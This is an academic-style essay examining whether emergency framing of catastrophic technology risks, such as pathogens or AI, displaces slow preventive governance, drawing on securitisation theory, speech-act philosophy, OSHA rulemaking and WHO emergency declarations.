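# Emergency framing of catastrophic technology risk and its effect on preventive governance

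## Emergency framing, preventive governance and the displacement claim

Emergency framing is the practice of presenting a danger as grave, imminent and in need of action outside ordinary procedure. People who warn of catastrophe from nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens, fossil fuels or artificial intelligence often speak this way, hoping to win support for prevention. The displacement claim is the critics' reply that emergency talk favours fast, exceptional and short-lived measures at the expense of the slow rules, inspections and institutions that prevent catastrophes.

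Suppose a campaigner says that a new technology may cause a catastrophe within two years. The regulator is working on a licensing law that would stop firms from running the technology until inspectors had approved their safety plans. It expects to need six years to draft the law, defend it in court and hire the inspectors. If the campaigner is right about the date, the law will come four years too late, and the government needs a faster measure. If the catastrophe is ten years off, the law would have taken effect four years before it, and a government that dropped the law for a hurried moratorium may have given up its best protection. But without the campaigner's warning, the government might have shelved the draft.

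Six years is a realistic time for writing a regulatory framework. *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026), by the law firm Morgan Lewis, reports that in 2019 the US Congress directed the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to write a licensing framework open to any reactor technology. The rule takes effect on 29 April 2026, about seven years later, according to *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors*, by the law firm Hogan Lovells. The NRC calls it the first new reactor licensing framework in decades. The commission designed the rule partly to make licensing quicker and cheaper, so the case shows how long a framework takes to write but not how alarm affects one.

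### The terms

Framing an issue means selecting some aspects of it and making them salient to promote a particular definition of the problem and a particular remedy. McHugh, Lemos and Morrison take this definition from the communication scholar Robert Entman in *Risk? Crisis? Emergency?* (2021), their review of research on climate emergency language. An emergency frame promotes a remedy outside ordinary procedure. A speaker who calls a danger grave without saying when it will occur, and asks for a statute and an inspectorate, is giving a warning without using an emergency frame.

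Preventive governance means the standing laws, standards, inspections and institutions that lower the chance of a catastrophe before it begins. Displacement means that the emergency frame weakens, delays or blocks preventive governance, compared with what would have happened without the frame. A government's work can be divided into an urgent agenda of matters that need an immediate decision and a standing agenda of matters that need steady work but have no deadline. The licensing law is on the standing agenda, and the critics worry about what happens to it once the campaigner's warning is on the urgent agenda.

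People often use risk, crisis and emergency interchangeably, though the words suggest different responses. For McHugh and colleagues, a risk lies in the future, may turn out well or badly, and invites calculation and planning under fairly low political pressure. A crisis adds threat and urgency. They reserve "emergency" for even more pressing situations, such as a medical emergency or a natural disaster, where the danger is immediate and at least partly unexpected.

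Maloy, in *Beyond Crisis and Emergency*, separates crisis from emergency by timing. An emergency is a danger near its beginning, and the right response is to react and limit the damage. A crisis is a danger near its end, at a turning point where someone has to choose a direction. Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, governments restricted gatherings to slow the virus and gain time, which was emergency management. The later search for a "new normal" was closer to crisis management. Maloy adds that rapid action is essential in an emergency but arguably destroys the strategic choices that a crisis demands. Maloy concedes that this distinction is sharper than ordinary usage. Under it, the campaigner is using the vocabulary of emergency for a catastrophe expected in two years, which is strictly a risk with a near date, because it has not begun and there is no damage yet to limit.

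### The claim of an emergency and the fact of one

In *Emergency Claims and Democratic Action*, the political theorist Rubenstein (2015) proposes that scholars study "emergency claims", which are claims by particular actors to particular audiences that a situation is an emergency. Audiences may accept, ignore or reject these claims whether or not they are true. The displacement claim concerns the effects of making an emergency claim, so the campaigner could be right about the two years and still weaken the licensing law. Whether the warning is true does affect how much that loss matters.

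Some scientists have tried to pin the fact down with a formula. Lenton, Rockström and colleagues (2019), in *Climate tipping points*, define an emergency as the product of risk and urgency:

E = R × U = p × D × τ / T

Here p is the probability of the bad outcome, D the damage, τ the time it takes to react to an alert, and T the time left to avoid the outcome. They consider control lost when τ / T exceeds 1. The regulator that needs six years to pass a law and has two years' warning has a ratio of 3. For climate tipping points, they argue that T may already have shrunk towards zero, while reaching net zero emissions takes 30 years at best. They still call for action, because how fast the damage builds up may still be partly under human control.

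The formula is mostly useful for showing what people disagree about. T is an estimate, and if the catastrophe the campaigner warns of is ten years away, the ratio falls to 0.6 and the same law arrives in time. τ depends on the chosen response, so a quicker measure lowers the ratio without reducing the danger. People can also agree on the physical facts and still disagree about whether to call the situation an emergency. Mittiga (2025), for instance, argues against the theorists Lazar and Wallace that there are compelling reasons for regarding climate change as an emergency.

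### Why prevention is slow and politically weak

The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which writes workplace safety rules, is an unusually well documented example of how fast preventive governance ordinarily moves. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, examined 58 significant standards that OSHA completed between 1981 and 2010 (*Workplace Safety and Health*, 2012). The standards took an average of 93 months to complete, with a range of 15 months to 19 years.

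OSHA spends most of that time winning consent and assembling evidence that will hold up in court. It has to show, industry by industry, that employers can meet a standard technically and can afford it. Its staff visit worksites to check this, generally only with the employer's permission. If they need an industry survey, designing it and getting it approved takes at least a year. OSHA then proposes a text, takes public comments and holds hearings at which the parties may cross-examine one another's witnesses. Afterward, anyone the rule harms has 60 days to ask a court to review it. At least five people typically work on each standard. Defenders of the process regard its slowness as a deliberate way to balance protection for workers against the burden on employers.

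A standard can fail to win consent whether it is developed quickly or slowly. The fastest standard in the set, an update of permissible exposure limits, took 15 months, and a court later threw out all of it. The ergonomics standard took more than eight years, and Congress cancelled it.

It is hard to show what even a successful rule has achieved. OSHA's "lockout/tagout" standard requires devices that stop heavy machinery from starting while somebody cleans or repairs it. OSHA began work on the standard in January 1977 and finished in September 1989. In a 2000 review, it credited the standard with a 55 percent fall in machinery deaths at ten steel producers between 1990 and 1997. Employers had to pay for the devices from the start, but the evidence of benefit came 23 years after the work began, and nobody can identify a particular worker whose life the rule saved.

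The officials Nathan and Hyams (2021) interviewed for *Global policymakers and catastrophic risk* describe the same weakness from inside government. The researchers recruited 16 people working on artificial intelligence or biotechnology policy through trusted contacts and referrals, so the study can show which attitudes exist but not how common they are. One senior epidemiologist said that public health agencies find it very hard to get steady funding year after year. A health security expert described requesting preparedness money from a treasury and being asked what the return on the investment would be. Another interviewee blamed overload, comparing lawmakers to single parents with three jobs.

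### Three versions of the displacement claim

Critics who say that emergency talk crowds out prevention may be making quite different claims, and evidence for one claim often does not support the others.

One version of the displacement claim holds that when people hear that one matter is an emergency, they become less concerned about others. Experimenters can test this psychological claim directly. McHugh and colleagues list it among the questions researchers had not yet answered, such as whether falling coverage of climate change during the pandemic had altered how people perceived the climate risk.

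A second version is about resources, meaning agenda space, money and authority, and doesn't require anyone's feelings to change. A minister may worry about the licensing law as much as ever but have no lawyers left to draft it. Experts and officials told GAO that something similar happened at OSHA, where shifting priority to one standard took attention away from several others. In the research that McHugh and colleagues reviewed, emergency government typically reduces attention to everything outside the emergency, shifts resources on a large scale, and gives the executive more power relative to the legislature. Rubenstein notes a related bias, which is that emergency claims often work against the victims of chronic bad situations, who may suffer as much but have no sudden event to point to.

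The remaining version of the displacement claim is that emergency framing leads governments to respond to the danger itself with a decree, a temporary ban or a task force with a one-year budget instead of a licensing law. Scholars of securitisation, the process by which an audience comes to accept an issue as an existential threat that justifies extraordinary measures, have developed this version furthest. Maloy gives a reason that depends less on exceptional powers, which is that elections already push democratic governments towards short time horizons and the language of emergency encourages this. McHugh and colleagues add that the result can be "placebo policy", which relieves the pressure to be seen doing something but leaves the causes alone, unlike "treatment policy", which addresses them.

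If only the concern version or only the resource version is true, the campaigner's own cause may do well at the expense of other causes, and the campaigner could defend that as the right priority. But if the form version is true, raising the alarm damages the campaigner's own cause.

### The rival claim

The opposing view is that alarm makes prevention politically possible. Preventive governance is slow, its benefits are hard to see and its costs come early, so the standing agenda may not move until something disrupts it. On this account, campaigning gets the regulator its lawyers rather than taking them away. McHugh and colleagues also allow that a crisis can open a policy window, a short period in which a problem, a ready proposal and political willingness coincide, and that some actors will use the window for treatment policy.

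Several policymakers in Nathan and Hyams' study came close to this view. They described governance as reactive and thought that improvements tend to come only after a disaster. A government adviser, speaking in late 2019, recalled that the United States rethought its approach to threats only after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and feared that pandemic preparedness would also change only after a disaster.

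This testimony is weaker support for the rival claim than it appears, because the adviser was talking about a disaster that had already happened. Emergency framing of a catastrophic technology requires people to act on a warning before any disaster, and an audience that would respond to a disaster may not respond to a forecast. One interviewee said that talk of global catastrophic risk "scares" senior leaders and strikes officials as too far out, and suggested the blander term "tail end risk mitigation". Another possibility, then, is that the framing has no effect in either direction, because the people who write the rules stop listening.

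### What would decide between them

The obvious evidence for displacement is a case in which somebody raised an alarm and prevention stayed weak. Such cases are plentiful, and on their own they prove very little. Prevention is weak in most fields most of the time, with or without an alarm. Displacement is a difference between two outcomes:

displacement = G(without the frame) − G(with the frame)

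where G is the strength of preventive governance at some chosen later date. A positive result supports the critics and a negative one supports the rival claim. Observers only ever see one of the two terms for any given case, and they have to estimate the other from something comparable: a similar city that made no declaration, a similar danger that nobody called an emergency, the trend before the alarm, or a randomly chosen group of people who read a calmer message.

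Poor comparisons can overstate either the harm or the benefit of emergency framing. Campaigners tend to use emergency language where ordinary politics has already failed, so prevention in those places may be weak for reasons that predate the framing. Ignoring this overstates displacement. Accidents, on the other hand, produce both alarm and regulation, and an observer who credits the regulation to the alarm will overstate support for the rival claim that alarm strengthens prevention.

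OSHA's record shows how hard this is to test, even with good data. For 9 of the 58 standards that GAO examined, Congress or the courts had set time frames. Those 9 took about 55 months on average, roughly half as long as the rest. Outside pressure may have sped them up, but Congress had also exempted at least 3 of the 9 from some of the usual procedures, and legislators presumably choose hazards on which they already agree. The figures also leave out what happened to other standards while staff rushed to meet a deadline, which is where the resource version predicts a loss. An adequate test would have to follow the whole standing agenda. A statutory time frame also differs from an emergency frame. OSHA has a procedure for emergency temporary standards, but it issued none between 1983 and GAO's report in 2012 because it found the required evidence too difficult to compile.

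Each version of the claim also needs its own measurement. Experiments can show whether a message lowers concern for other matters, but lower concern counts as displacement only if weaker governance follows. Testing the resource version means comparing budgets, staff and legislative time before and after an alarm, and comparing those changes with places or issues that had no alarm. Testing the form version means checking whether the measures are permanent, whether anyone funds and inspects them, and whether they survive after attention moves on. The choice of date can reverse the result, because an alarm might speed up a law's passage in the first year but leave the law without inspectors by the tenth.

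McHugh and colleagues concluded that there is "no simple answer" to whether the emergency frame helps climate policy, and observed that crisis research typically has no agreed standard for judging how well governments respond. The displacement claim can be judged more narrowly, by whether the licensing law exists, when it came into force and whether anyone enforces it. If alarmed jurisdictions went on to enact and enforce as much licensing law as otherwise similar calm ones, the displacement claim would be doubtful, however chaotic the emergency measures had been.

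## How declaring an emergency changes politics: securitisation and speech acts

A campaigner who says that a new technology may cause a catastrophe within two years is describing a risk, accurately or not. Scholars of securitisation argue that the statement can also change what a government may legitimately do, because a public that accepts it may allow measures that nobody would have tolerated before. Their argument comes from the philosophy of language, and the view that alarm leads to a decree instead of a licensing law relies on some version of it.

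### Warning, declaring and alarming

In *How to Do Things with Words*, the Oxford philosopher J. L. Austin (1962) used the term "performatives" for utterances that carry out an action. When the person chosen to name a ship breaks a bottle against it and says "I name this ship the *Queen Elizabeth*", the speaker names the ship by saying so. People also bet, promise and bequeath by saying that they do. Austin used such examples to challenge philosophers' long-held assumption that to say something is always to state something true or false.

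A performative cannot be false, but it can go wrong. Austin gave six conditions for success:

1. An accepted procedure exists in which certain people, in certain circumstances, say certain words to a certain effect.
2. The people and circumstances in this case are the right ones for that procedure.
3. Everyone taking part carries out the procedure correctly.
4. They carry it out completely.
5. If the procedure calls for particular thoughts or intentions, the participants have them.
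6. They behave accordingly afterwards.

If any of the first four conditions fails, the act misfires and does not happen at all. A stranger who smashes the bottle and announces that the ship is the *Mr. Stalin* has not named it. If either of the last two fails, the act happens but is hollow, as when someone makes a promise without meaning to keep it. Austin calls this an abuse of the procedure.

Both kinds of failure occur with emergencies. If a president declares an emergency under a statute that gives the power to parliament, the declaration misfires. A city council that validly declares an emergency and then changes nothing has broken the sixth condition, which is what critics mean when they complain of declarations that substitute for plans. The campaigner can claim that there is an emergency but cannot declare one, because there is no procedure for a private citizen to invoke.

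Austin later found it hard to separate performatives from ordinary statements, so he instead distinguished three acts that a speaker may perform at once. The locutionary act is saying words with a certain meaning. The illocutionary act is what the speaker does in saying them, such as warning, ordering or promising. The perlocutionary act is what the speaker brings about by saying them, such as convincing, deterring or frightening somebody. A campaigner who tells the government that a catastrophe may come within two years performs the illocutionary act of warning. The perlocutionary act may be frightening a minister, winning a moratorium or losing the audience's attention.

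Illocutionary acts depend on convention. Austin thought a judge who heard the words could decide whether the campaigner had warned anyone, but not whether the campaigner had convinced anyone. A warning does need what he called uptake, meaning that the hearers understand the words and recognise them as a warning, though they do not have to believe it. Perlocutionary effects, such as belief or alarm, do not depend on convention and may be quite different from what the speaker wanted. Austin's example "I tried to warn him but only succeeded in alarming him" fits the critics' argument.

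Displacement is usually a perlocutionary effect, meaning that it may result from an emergency claim but isn't part of the act of making one. Whether the legislature will carry on with the licensing law is therefore an empirical question that can't be settled from the claim's meaning or force. The exception is a declaration with legal consequences of its own. If a constitution suspends parliament whenever the president declares an emergency, the loss of debate is part of the act of declaring it.

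### The Copenhagen School

The Copenhagen School is a group of researchers from the Copenhagen Peace Research Institute, most notably Barry Buzan and Ole Wæver. According to Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025), they developed the idea of securitisation during arguments in the 1990s over what "security" should mean. The word had traditionally meant a state's capacity to defend itself militarily, and reformers wanted it to cover the environment, welfare and migration too. In *Securitization and Desecuritization*, Wæver objected that traditionalists and reformers both assumed that security exists before anyone talks about it and that more of it is better. He proposed studying the act of calling something a security problem. A state representative who does this claims a special right to use whatever means are necessary to stop the problem.

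Buzan, Wæver and Jaap de Wilde built a general framework on this proposal in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). In a passage that E-International Relations' *Securitisation Theory* quotes, they compare the act to betting, giving a promise and naming a ship. In their account, a speaker (the securitising actor) says that something of value (the referent object) faces a threat to its existence, and asks for measures that the usual rules would forbid. This is a securitising move. The issue becomes securitised only if the relevant audience accepts the claim, and the speaker or the government may then break rules that would otherwise bind them.

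The threat has to be existential because that gives anyone who accepts it as real a reason to deal with it before anything else. A security problem in Wæver's sense could destroy the political order within which people settle all their other questions, so failure to deal with it would make everything else irrelevant. A campaigner who says that no other policy will matter if the technology gets out of control is making this argument, with humanity instead of the state as the referent object. Buzan and Wæver later called securitisation on that scale macrosecuritisation.

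The 1998 book gives three conditions that make success more likely. The speaker should follow the grammar of security by telling a story with an existential threat, a point of no return and a possible way out. The speaker should also have authority, and the threat should have features that people already find threatening, such as tanks or polluted water. Albert (2022), in *Climate emergency and securitization politics*, reports the school's view that politicians, military officials, defence experts and intelligence agencies are best placed to succeed, though their power is never absolute. The campaigner can easily follow the grammar but has little authority and, when the technology is new, no past damage to cite.

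The authors are less clear about what counts as success. In one passage they require only that the claim resonate enough to make emergency measures legitimate, even if nobody adopts them, but in another they list emergency action as a component of successful securitisation. As Albert notes, attempts to securitise climate change have failed by the stricter standard, because states have not suspended routine democratic procedures to cut emissions faster. Judging those attempts by the looser standard would require knowing what the public would now tolerate, which is much harder to establish.

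### Why Wæver wanted less security

Wæver developed his view by studying Cold War Europe. The communist governments of Eastern Europe treated nearly all contact between their citizens and the West as a potential threat, which gave them a pretext for suppressing it. West German politicians responded by accepting the existing borders and regimes for the time being. This removed some of the threats, so the regimes had fewer excuses, and travel, trade and human rights could become open to negotiation. Wæver summed up the aim as "less security, more politics". He called the general process desecuritisation, the return of an issue from emergency treatment to ordinary bargaining.

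On Wæver's account, security and insecurity are not opposites, because in both cases people believe they face a security problem. They differ only in whether people have a response to it. He wanted a third situation, in which people no longer handle the matter as a security problem. The danger may still be there, and officials may be working on it every day, so his preference is not the same as complacency.

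Wæver then argued that environmental damage should not become a security issue, because security concerns a contest of wills and polluters seldom intend the harm they do. In his view, the vocabulary of security encourages people to look for a foreign culprit and overlook their own contribution. It is also conservative, since security means defending whatever exists. Buzan granted that the security label has enormous power to mobilise people, but thought there might be more to gain from making producers and consumers count environmental costs than from giving the state emergency powers. He suggested that problems caused by slow processes may need remedies that are also processes.

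This is close to the displacement claim, and critics of emergency framing often cite it as such, but the two differ. Wæver relies partly on Richard Moss's warning that security thinking produces centralised state responses. Moss's example for environmental threats was the centralised regulatory agency, which he considered inefficient for most environmental problems. A regulator that can refuse licences and send inspectors is one such agency. If Moss was right about the tendency, the campaigner's alarm would make the licensing law more likely, and he would object that the government had chosen the wrong instrument. Wæver and Moss objected to leaving these problems to the state, which is different from preferring slow law to fast decree.

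The Cold War case also differs from the campaigner's because the people invoking security in Eastern Europe already held power and used it to prevent change, whereas the campaigner has no power and wants the government to do something it is reluctant to do. Wæver thought the policy of reassurance had softened the regimes, but conceded that it did not prove instrumental to the upheaval of 1989.

### From securitisation to displacement

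A critic can still use the theory to predict that emergency measures will displace preventive law. On this account, the claim that survival is at stake makes delay look reckless, so legislators cut debate short. The demand for speed and secrecy shifts authority to the executive and the security agencies, which use powers they already have, such as decrees, bans and deployments, instead of waiting for a statute. When the alarm fades, the exceptional measures lapse, and the licensing law is no nearer because nobody has worked on it in the meantime.

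Some of these steps are true by definition and others could turn out to be false.

| Step | Kind of claim | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| A speaker presents an existential threat and asks for exceptional measures | Definition of a securitising move | Nothing; without this there is no move |
| The audience accepts, and exceptional measures become legitimate | Definition of success, on the looser standard | Nothing in general, though a particular audience may refuse |
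| Legislators cut debate short | Empirical | Hearings and consultations run to their usual length |
| Authority moves to executives and security agencies | Empirical | The legislature or a civilian regulator takes the lead |
| Exceptional measures replace rules | Empirical | The government takes the measures and passes the law as well |
| The measures lapse and leave prevention weaker | Empirical | Permanent rules follow that would not have existed otherwise |

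The Copenhagen School defines a securitised issue by contrast with normal politics, but normal politics on the issue can continue after it is securitised. The argument that emergency measures replace normal politics most often goes wrong by overlooking this. A government could ban the technology for six months and use that time to finish the licensing law, with different officials working on each. To show replacement, a critic has to identify something that the ban used up, such as drafting time or the votes of legislators who now consider the matter closed.

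The stricter standard for success also creates a selection problem, because it counts a case as securitisation only once somebody has taken emergency measures. The finding that securitisation leads to emergency measures is then worthless as evidence, since researchers have left out every case where it did not. The omitted cases include alarms that produced an ordinary statute, and these would favour the rival view.

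Wæver wrote only that securitising a problem "tends to" lead to certain ways of handling it. He supported this with reasoning and a few European examples, but did not compare securitised problems with similar ones that had stayed in ordinary politics.

### Audiences, settings and routines

Thierry Balzacq made the best-known revision of the Copenhagen School's theory in *The Three Faces of Securitization* (2005). He thought the School had conflated two of Austin's acts. It described securitisation as illocutionary, something a speaker does in uttering the word, but made its success depend on persuading an audience, which is perlocutionary. Balzacq instead treated securitisation as a strategic practice of persuasion, whose result depends on the audience's state of mind, the circumstances, and the power that speaker and listeners each have. In later work that Albert quotes, he also drew attention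 to the speaker's tools, including metaphors, analogies, stereotypes and emotions.

Balzacq separated two kinds of audience support. The public may give moral support, but often only a parliament or similar body can give the formal support that authorises a measure. This weakens the prediction that debate ends early, because if the campaigner's moratorium needs a vote, legislators can ask for the licensing law in return. Audiences may also give neither kind of support. Albert cites Jeroen Warner and Ingrid Boas, who argue that audiences are often sceptical of climate emergency frames because the frames seem calculated.

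The revision is more realistic than the original but harder to test. Once the outcome depends on audience, setting and power, a researcher can explain any result afterwards by pointing to one of them. The revision becomes useful only if the researcher specifies beforehand which audience must agree and what conditions should lead it to agree.

Didier Bigo and Jef Huysmans thought the theory paid too much attention to dramatic speeches. Bigo, writing about immigration in Europe, argued that police officers, border guards and intelligence analysts turn migrants into a security matter through their daily work of checking visas, building databases and profiling travellers, without any minister announcing a threat. Huysmans wrote of "little security nothings", such as cameras, forms and software, each too minor to count as an exception to normal politics. Wæver had noticed something similar among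 security scholars. When the Cold War ended and their old subject shrank, they took up the environment, migration and drugs, partly to remain relevant and employed.

For the displacement claim, this means that an exceptional measure need not be short-lived. A measure adopted in alarm can become routine and last for decades. It may still do little to prevent catastrophes, since a permanent database of travellers, for example, may not make one any less likely. Comparing places with and without a declaration can also mislead, because a place that made no declaration may have quietly adopted much the same measures.

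Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde also allowed for routine, and their example fits the rival view. They wrote that if a threat persists, the sense of urgency becomes institutional, and nobody needs to argue for it afresh each time. In the Netherlands, mentioning the dikes is enough. Dutch water boards maintain them year after year and levy their own taxes to pay for it. This is preventive governance by any reasonable definition, and the dikes have the kind of priority that the theory associates with security. One example cannot show how often this happens, but it does show that security thinking and standing prevention can coexist.

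### The World Health Organization's declaration

The International Health Regulations (2005), a treaty to which nearly every state is a party, set out an unusually explicit procedure for declaring a public health emergency of international concern. Only the Director-General of the World Health Organization (WHO) may declare one. The event must be extraordinary, create a health risk for other states through the international spread of disease, and potentially require a coordinated international response.

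Before deciding, the Director-General consults the affected state and hears advice from an Emergency Committee of outside experts. In July 2022, Director-General Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus declared an emergency over mpox, a viral disease related to smallpox, although more committee members opposed the declaration than supported it. In Austin's terms, the declaration did not misfire, because the right person had followed the procedure, which does not require the experts to agree.

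After the declaration, the Director-General issues temporary recommendations on matters such as screening, vaccination and travel. These expire after three months unless the Director-General renews them, and governments may ignore them. WHO gains no power to close a border, order a lockdown or send inspectors into a country. National legislatures continue to sit, and no government automatically receives money. States may impose stricter measures than WHO advises, but they must explain them to WHO if the measures seriously disrupt international traffic. During the West African Ebola epidemic of 2014, many states restricted travellers from the affected countries although WHO had advised against general travel bans.

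This is quite different from securitisation as the Copenhagen School describes it. The treaty does not require an existential threat, and the Director-General gains only the authority to give a particular kind of advice. Governments take any exceptional measures under their own laws.

The formal declaration of an emergency over Covid-19 did not by itself cause the rush to exceptional measures that securitisation theory would lead one to expect. The Emergency Committee split over the new coronavirus on 22 and 23 January 2020, and Tedros waited until 30 January to declare an emergency. In its 2021 review, the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response called February a lost month because so many governments waited to see what would happen. On 11 March Tedros described the outbreak as a pandemic, a term that had no legal effect under the regulations at the time, and many governments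 imposed restrictions in the days after. The word may have prompted the restrictions, but hospitals in northern Italy were already overflowing, which is probably the better explanation.

The same treaty also provides for prevention, requiring states to maintain laboratories, disease surveillance and health services at ports and airports whether or not an emergency has been declared. It also sets out a way to return to normal. WHO ended the Covid-19 emergency in May 2023 and issued longer-term "standing recommendations" that August, which is roughly what desecuritisation would look like as a legal procedure. By contrast, WHO declared an emergency over polio in May 2014 and was still renewing the three-month recommendations more than ten years later, so an exceptional measure had become routine.

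On 1 June 2024 the World Health Assembly, WHO's governing body, adopted amendments that add a higher tier, the "pandemic emergency". They took effect on 19 September 2025 for the states that had not rejected them; the United States had. To reach the new tier, an event must already qualify as an international emergency and come from a communicable disease. It must also meet four further conditions:

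- it is spreading widely to and within several states, or is at high risk of doing so;
- it is exceeding the capacity of their health systems, or is at high risk of doing so;
- it is causing substantial social or economic disruption, or is at high risk of doing so;
- it requires rapid, equitable and enhanced international action that involves the whole of government and society.

The Director-General decides on the higher tier by the same process, and the recommendations that follow are still only advice. The amendments also require WHO to help states get fair access to vaccines, medicines and other health products in an emergency of either tier. In January 2020 the Emergency Committee had asked WHO to consider an intermediate alert level, below a full emergency, so that it could warn governments earlier. The states instead added a level above the existing emergency. This may make the gravest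 cases clearer, but it could also lead governments to wait for the higher tier before they act. Other provisions apply whether or not there is an emergency, including those for a national authority in each state to coordinate implementation and a committee of states to promote it.

The treaty shows that a system of standing rules can include emergency declarations without suspending the rules. Those declarations may still draw money and staff away from surveillance in practice, because governments can neglect a duty that remains in force.

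### Can emergencies widen democratic action?

Some political theorists reject the view that in an emergency leaders decide and everyone else obeys. That view owes much to the German jurist Carl Schmitt, who defined the sovereign as whoever decides on the exception. Bonnie Honig argues in *Emergency Politics* (2009) that this view makes emergencies look more exceptional than they are, because officials exercise discretion every day, and both officials and the public can still contest decisions during an emergency.

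Honig's main case is Louis Post, who was running the US Department of Labor in 1920. The Department of Justice had arrested thousands of immigrants as suspected revolutionaries and wanted to deport many of them, but a statute gave the power to deport to Post's department. He read the files, insisted on proper evidence and legal safeguards, and cancelled more than a thousand deportation warrants. Members of Congress tried to impeach him and failed. Despite real alarm, security officials did not automatically gain authority over deportations, because the law gave the decision to another department and Post was stubborn.

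In *Democracy and the Politics of the Extraordinary* (2008), Andreas Kalyvas argues that in rare periods large numbers of citizens mobilise outside existing institutions and remake the basic rules of their political order. Albert applies this to the climate movement. He treats an emergency claim by protesters as an attempt to disrupt a settled order from below, and points to the protest group Extinction Rebellion, which demands that citizens' assemblies decide how a society should decarbonise. He also draws on Michael Williams, who holds that securitisation can open political life to more people as well as violently exclude them.

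Historical cases only partly support these arguments. Post protected people by applying ordinary procedure despite the emergency, which shows that standing rules can survive an alarm, but not that the alarm improved them. The revolutions of 1989 seem closer to what Kalyvas has in mind, with crowds in the streets and, in Czechoslovakia, an unelected citizens' body, Civic Forum, that briefly seemed to speak for the whole society. But Wæver explains 1989 as the failure of a speech act. Communist leaders had kept order for decades by declaring threats to it. In the final crisis nobody at the centre was willing to do so again, and democratic action widened because the emergency claim had stopped working.

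A favourable test would be a movement that made an emergency claim, won, and left behind both wider participation and working institutions. Albert does not claim to have found one for the climate. He thinks it would take worsening climate disasters, an energy and economic crisis, and movements far stronger than today's, all at once, which he calls an unlikely best case. The nearest recent emergency he discusses is the energy crisis that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022. European governments, rather than protesters, set the priorities in that crisis. They planned rationing and faster permits for renewable energy while reopening coal plants and building terminals for imported gas.

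Even in his best case, Albert expects acting quickly to conflict with getting public consent. Residents already resist wind and solar farms, sometimes for good reasons, and a government in a hurry would have to override them or slow down. A programme lasting several decades would also have to survive elections its opponents might win, which would tempt its supporters to weaken the checks on executive power.

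## Risk politics and threats to humanity: alternatives to the national emergency

The Copenhagen School built its model around a state that faces an enemy and asks for exceptional powers. Catastrophes from new technology may fit that model badly. If nobody has yet built a feared pathogen, a state cannot name an enemy or say when the threat will arrive, and a pandemic would not stop at the border of the state that declared the emergency. Political scientists have therefore described a politics of risk, which needs no enemy, and a politics of threats to humanity, in which the species replaces the state as what must be protected.

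### Riskification

Corry (2012), in *Securitisation and 'riskification'*, defines a threat as a direct cause of harm and a risk as a condition that makes harm possible. He calls presenting a danger as a risk "riskification", and argues that it has its own logic, advantages and dangers rather than being a form of securitisation. He was responding to writers who, in his view, conflated these two kinds of politics by treating risk as the new security. They argued that governments that talk about risk can extend exceptional measures to dangers that are merely possible, and then make those measures permanent.

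Suppose a group has engineered a lethal virus and intends to release it. The group is a direct cause of harm, and the government will try to find it, seize the virus and perhaps close the borders. Now suppose there is no such group. Companies still sell synthetic DNA to order, some laboratories handle dangerous viruses under weak rules, and hospitals have few spare beds. None of these conditions alone would start an epidemic, but together they make a man-made one possible and hard to contain. Someone who riskifies the danger asks for checks on DNA orders, laboratory inspections and more hospital capacity.

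Securitisation calls for defending something valuable against an outside threat that nobody can govern, while riskification calls for changing the valuable thing itself, by making a society less vulnerable and better at governing its own activities. This work has no natural end, because the conditions it addresses do not disappear on a particular day. Corry calls riskification "second-order" security politics and says that it promotes long-term precautionary governance.

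| An engineered pathogen | Securitisation | Riskification |
|---|---|---|
| The danger | A group is about to release a virus | Easy access to DNA synthesis and weak laboratory rules make a release possible |
| Target of the measures | The group and its virus | Suppliers, laboratories and hospitals |
| Typical measures | Raids, border closures, emergency powers | Checks on DNA orders, laboratory licences, disease surveillance |
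| Who leads | The executive and security agencies | Regulators and technical experts |
| When the measures end | When the threat has gone | No fixed end, but regular review |
| What can go wrong | Officials abuse their powers and neglect the underlying causes | Officials intrude permanently because of remote possibilities |

The right-hand column comes close to describing preventive governance. A campaigner who could win support in those terms might get a licensing law without claiming an emergency. But a campaigner who uses the language of risk can no longer claim that the problem must be dealt with before everything else. A risk has to compete with all the other risks, as the health security expert found when their treasury asked about the return on preparedness spending. Corry's distinction shows what a campaigner could ask for in calmer terms, but not that a legislature would listen.

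### The two logics in climate documents

If riskification is more than a scholar's category, officials working on a long-term danger should sometimes speak and act in its terms rather than in those of securitisation. Morsut and Rhinard (2025), in *The collective securitisation of climate change*, looked for this in 388 documents on adapting to climate change, 219 from the United Nations and 169 from the European Union, dated between 1972 and 2023. They marked each relevant paragraph as threat language or risk language, set aside paragraphs with neither, and then judged which kind predominated in each document. They also examined the actors and tools involved, counting appeals to high-level authority or military means as signs of threat thinking, and scientific expertise and assessment methods as signs of risk thinking. They interviewed eleven officials as a check.

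At the UN, risk language dominated throughout. In the late 1980s experts concluded that emissions cuts would come too late, and adaptation went from a side issue to an "urgent" one. This urgency led to decades of technical work. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's climate science body, issued guidelines for assessing impacts in 1994. The UN Environment Programme published a handbook in 1998, and in the early 2000s UN bodies urged states to write national adaptation programmes. The Paris Agreement of 2015 made adaptation an objective in its own right.

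The EU gave adaptation little attention until the mid-2000s, then adopted the UN's methods with help from experts and officials who worked with both organisations. It also used more threat language than the UN. A 2008 paper on climate change and international security described climate change as a "threat multiplier", and Morsut and Rhinard attribute such language partly to the EU's foreign policy officials. Threat language returned in 2018, when the Commission and the European Environment Agency reviewed the adaptation strategy and linked it to migration and security abroad. The new 2021 strategy returned to risk assessment. Even in the EU, threat language remained much rarer than risk language.

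The two logics are therefore only partly distinct. The researchers could distinguish them well enough to chart each over fifty years, and offices with a security remit tended towards the logic of threats. But the same organisation, and sometimes the same text, used both. EU papers from 2007 and 2008 called for "extraordinary action" alongside long-term strategies, and a high-level UN meeting in 2007 discussed an "existential risk" that required urgent risk management. Morsut and Rhinard also treat riskification as a variety of securitisation, although Corry had denied that it was one.

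The UN record is mild evidence against the displacement claim, which holds that urgent language drives out slow work, because the two went together for decades. The evidence is only mild partly because adaptation suits risk thinking unusually well, since the damage builds up gradually and there is no enemy. The researchers also had no similar field without urgent language for comparison. And documents show what officials wrote, which may differ greatly from whether protective work, such as raising sea walls, was done.

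### Speaking for humanity

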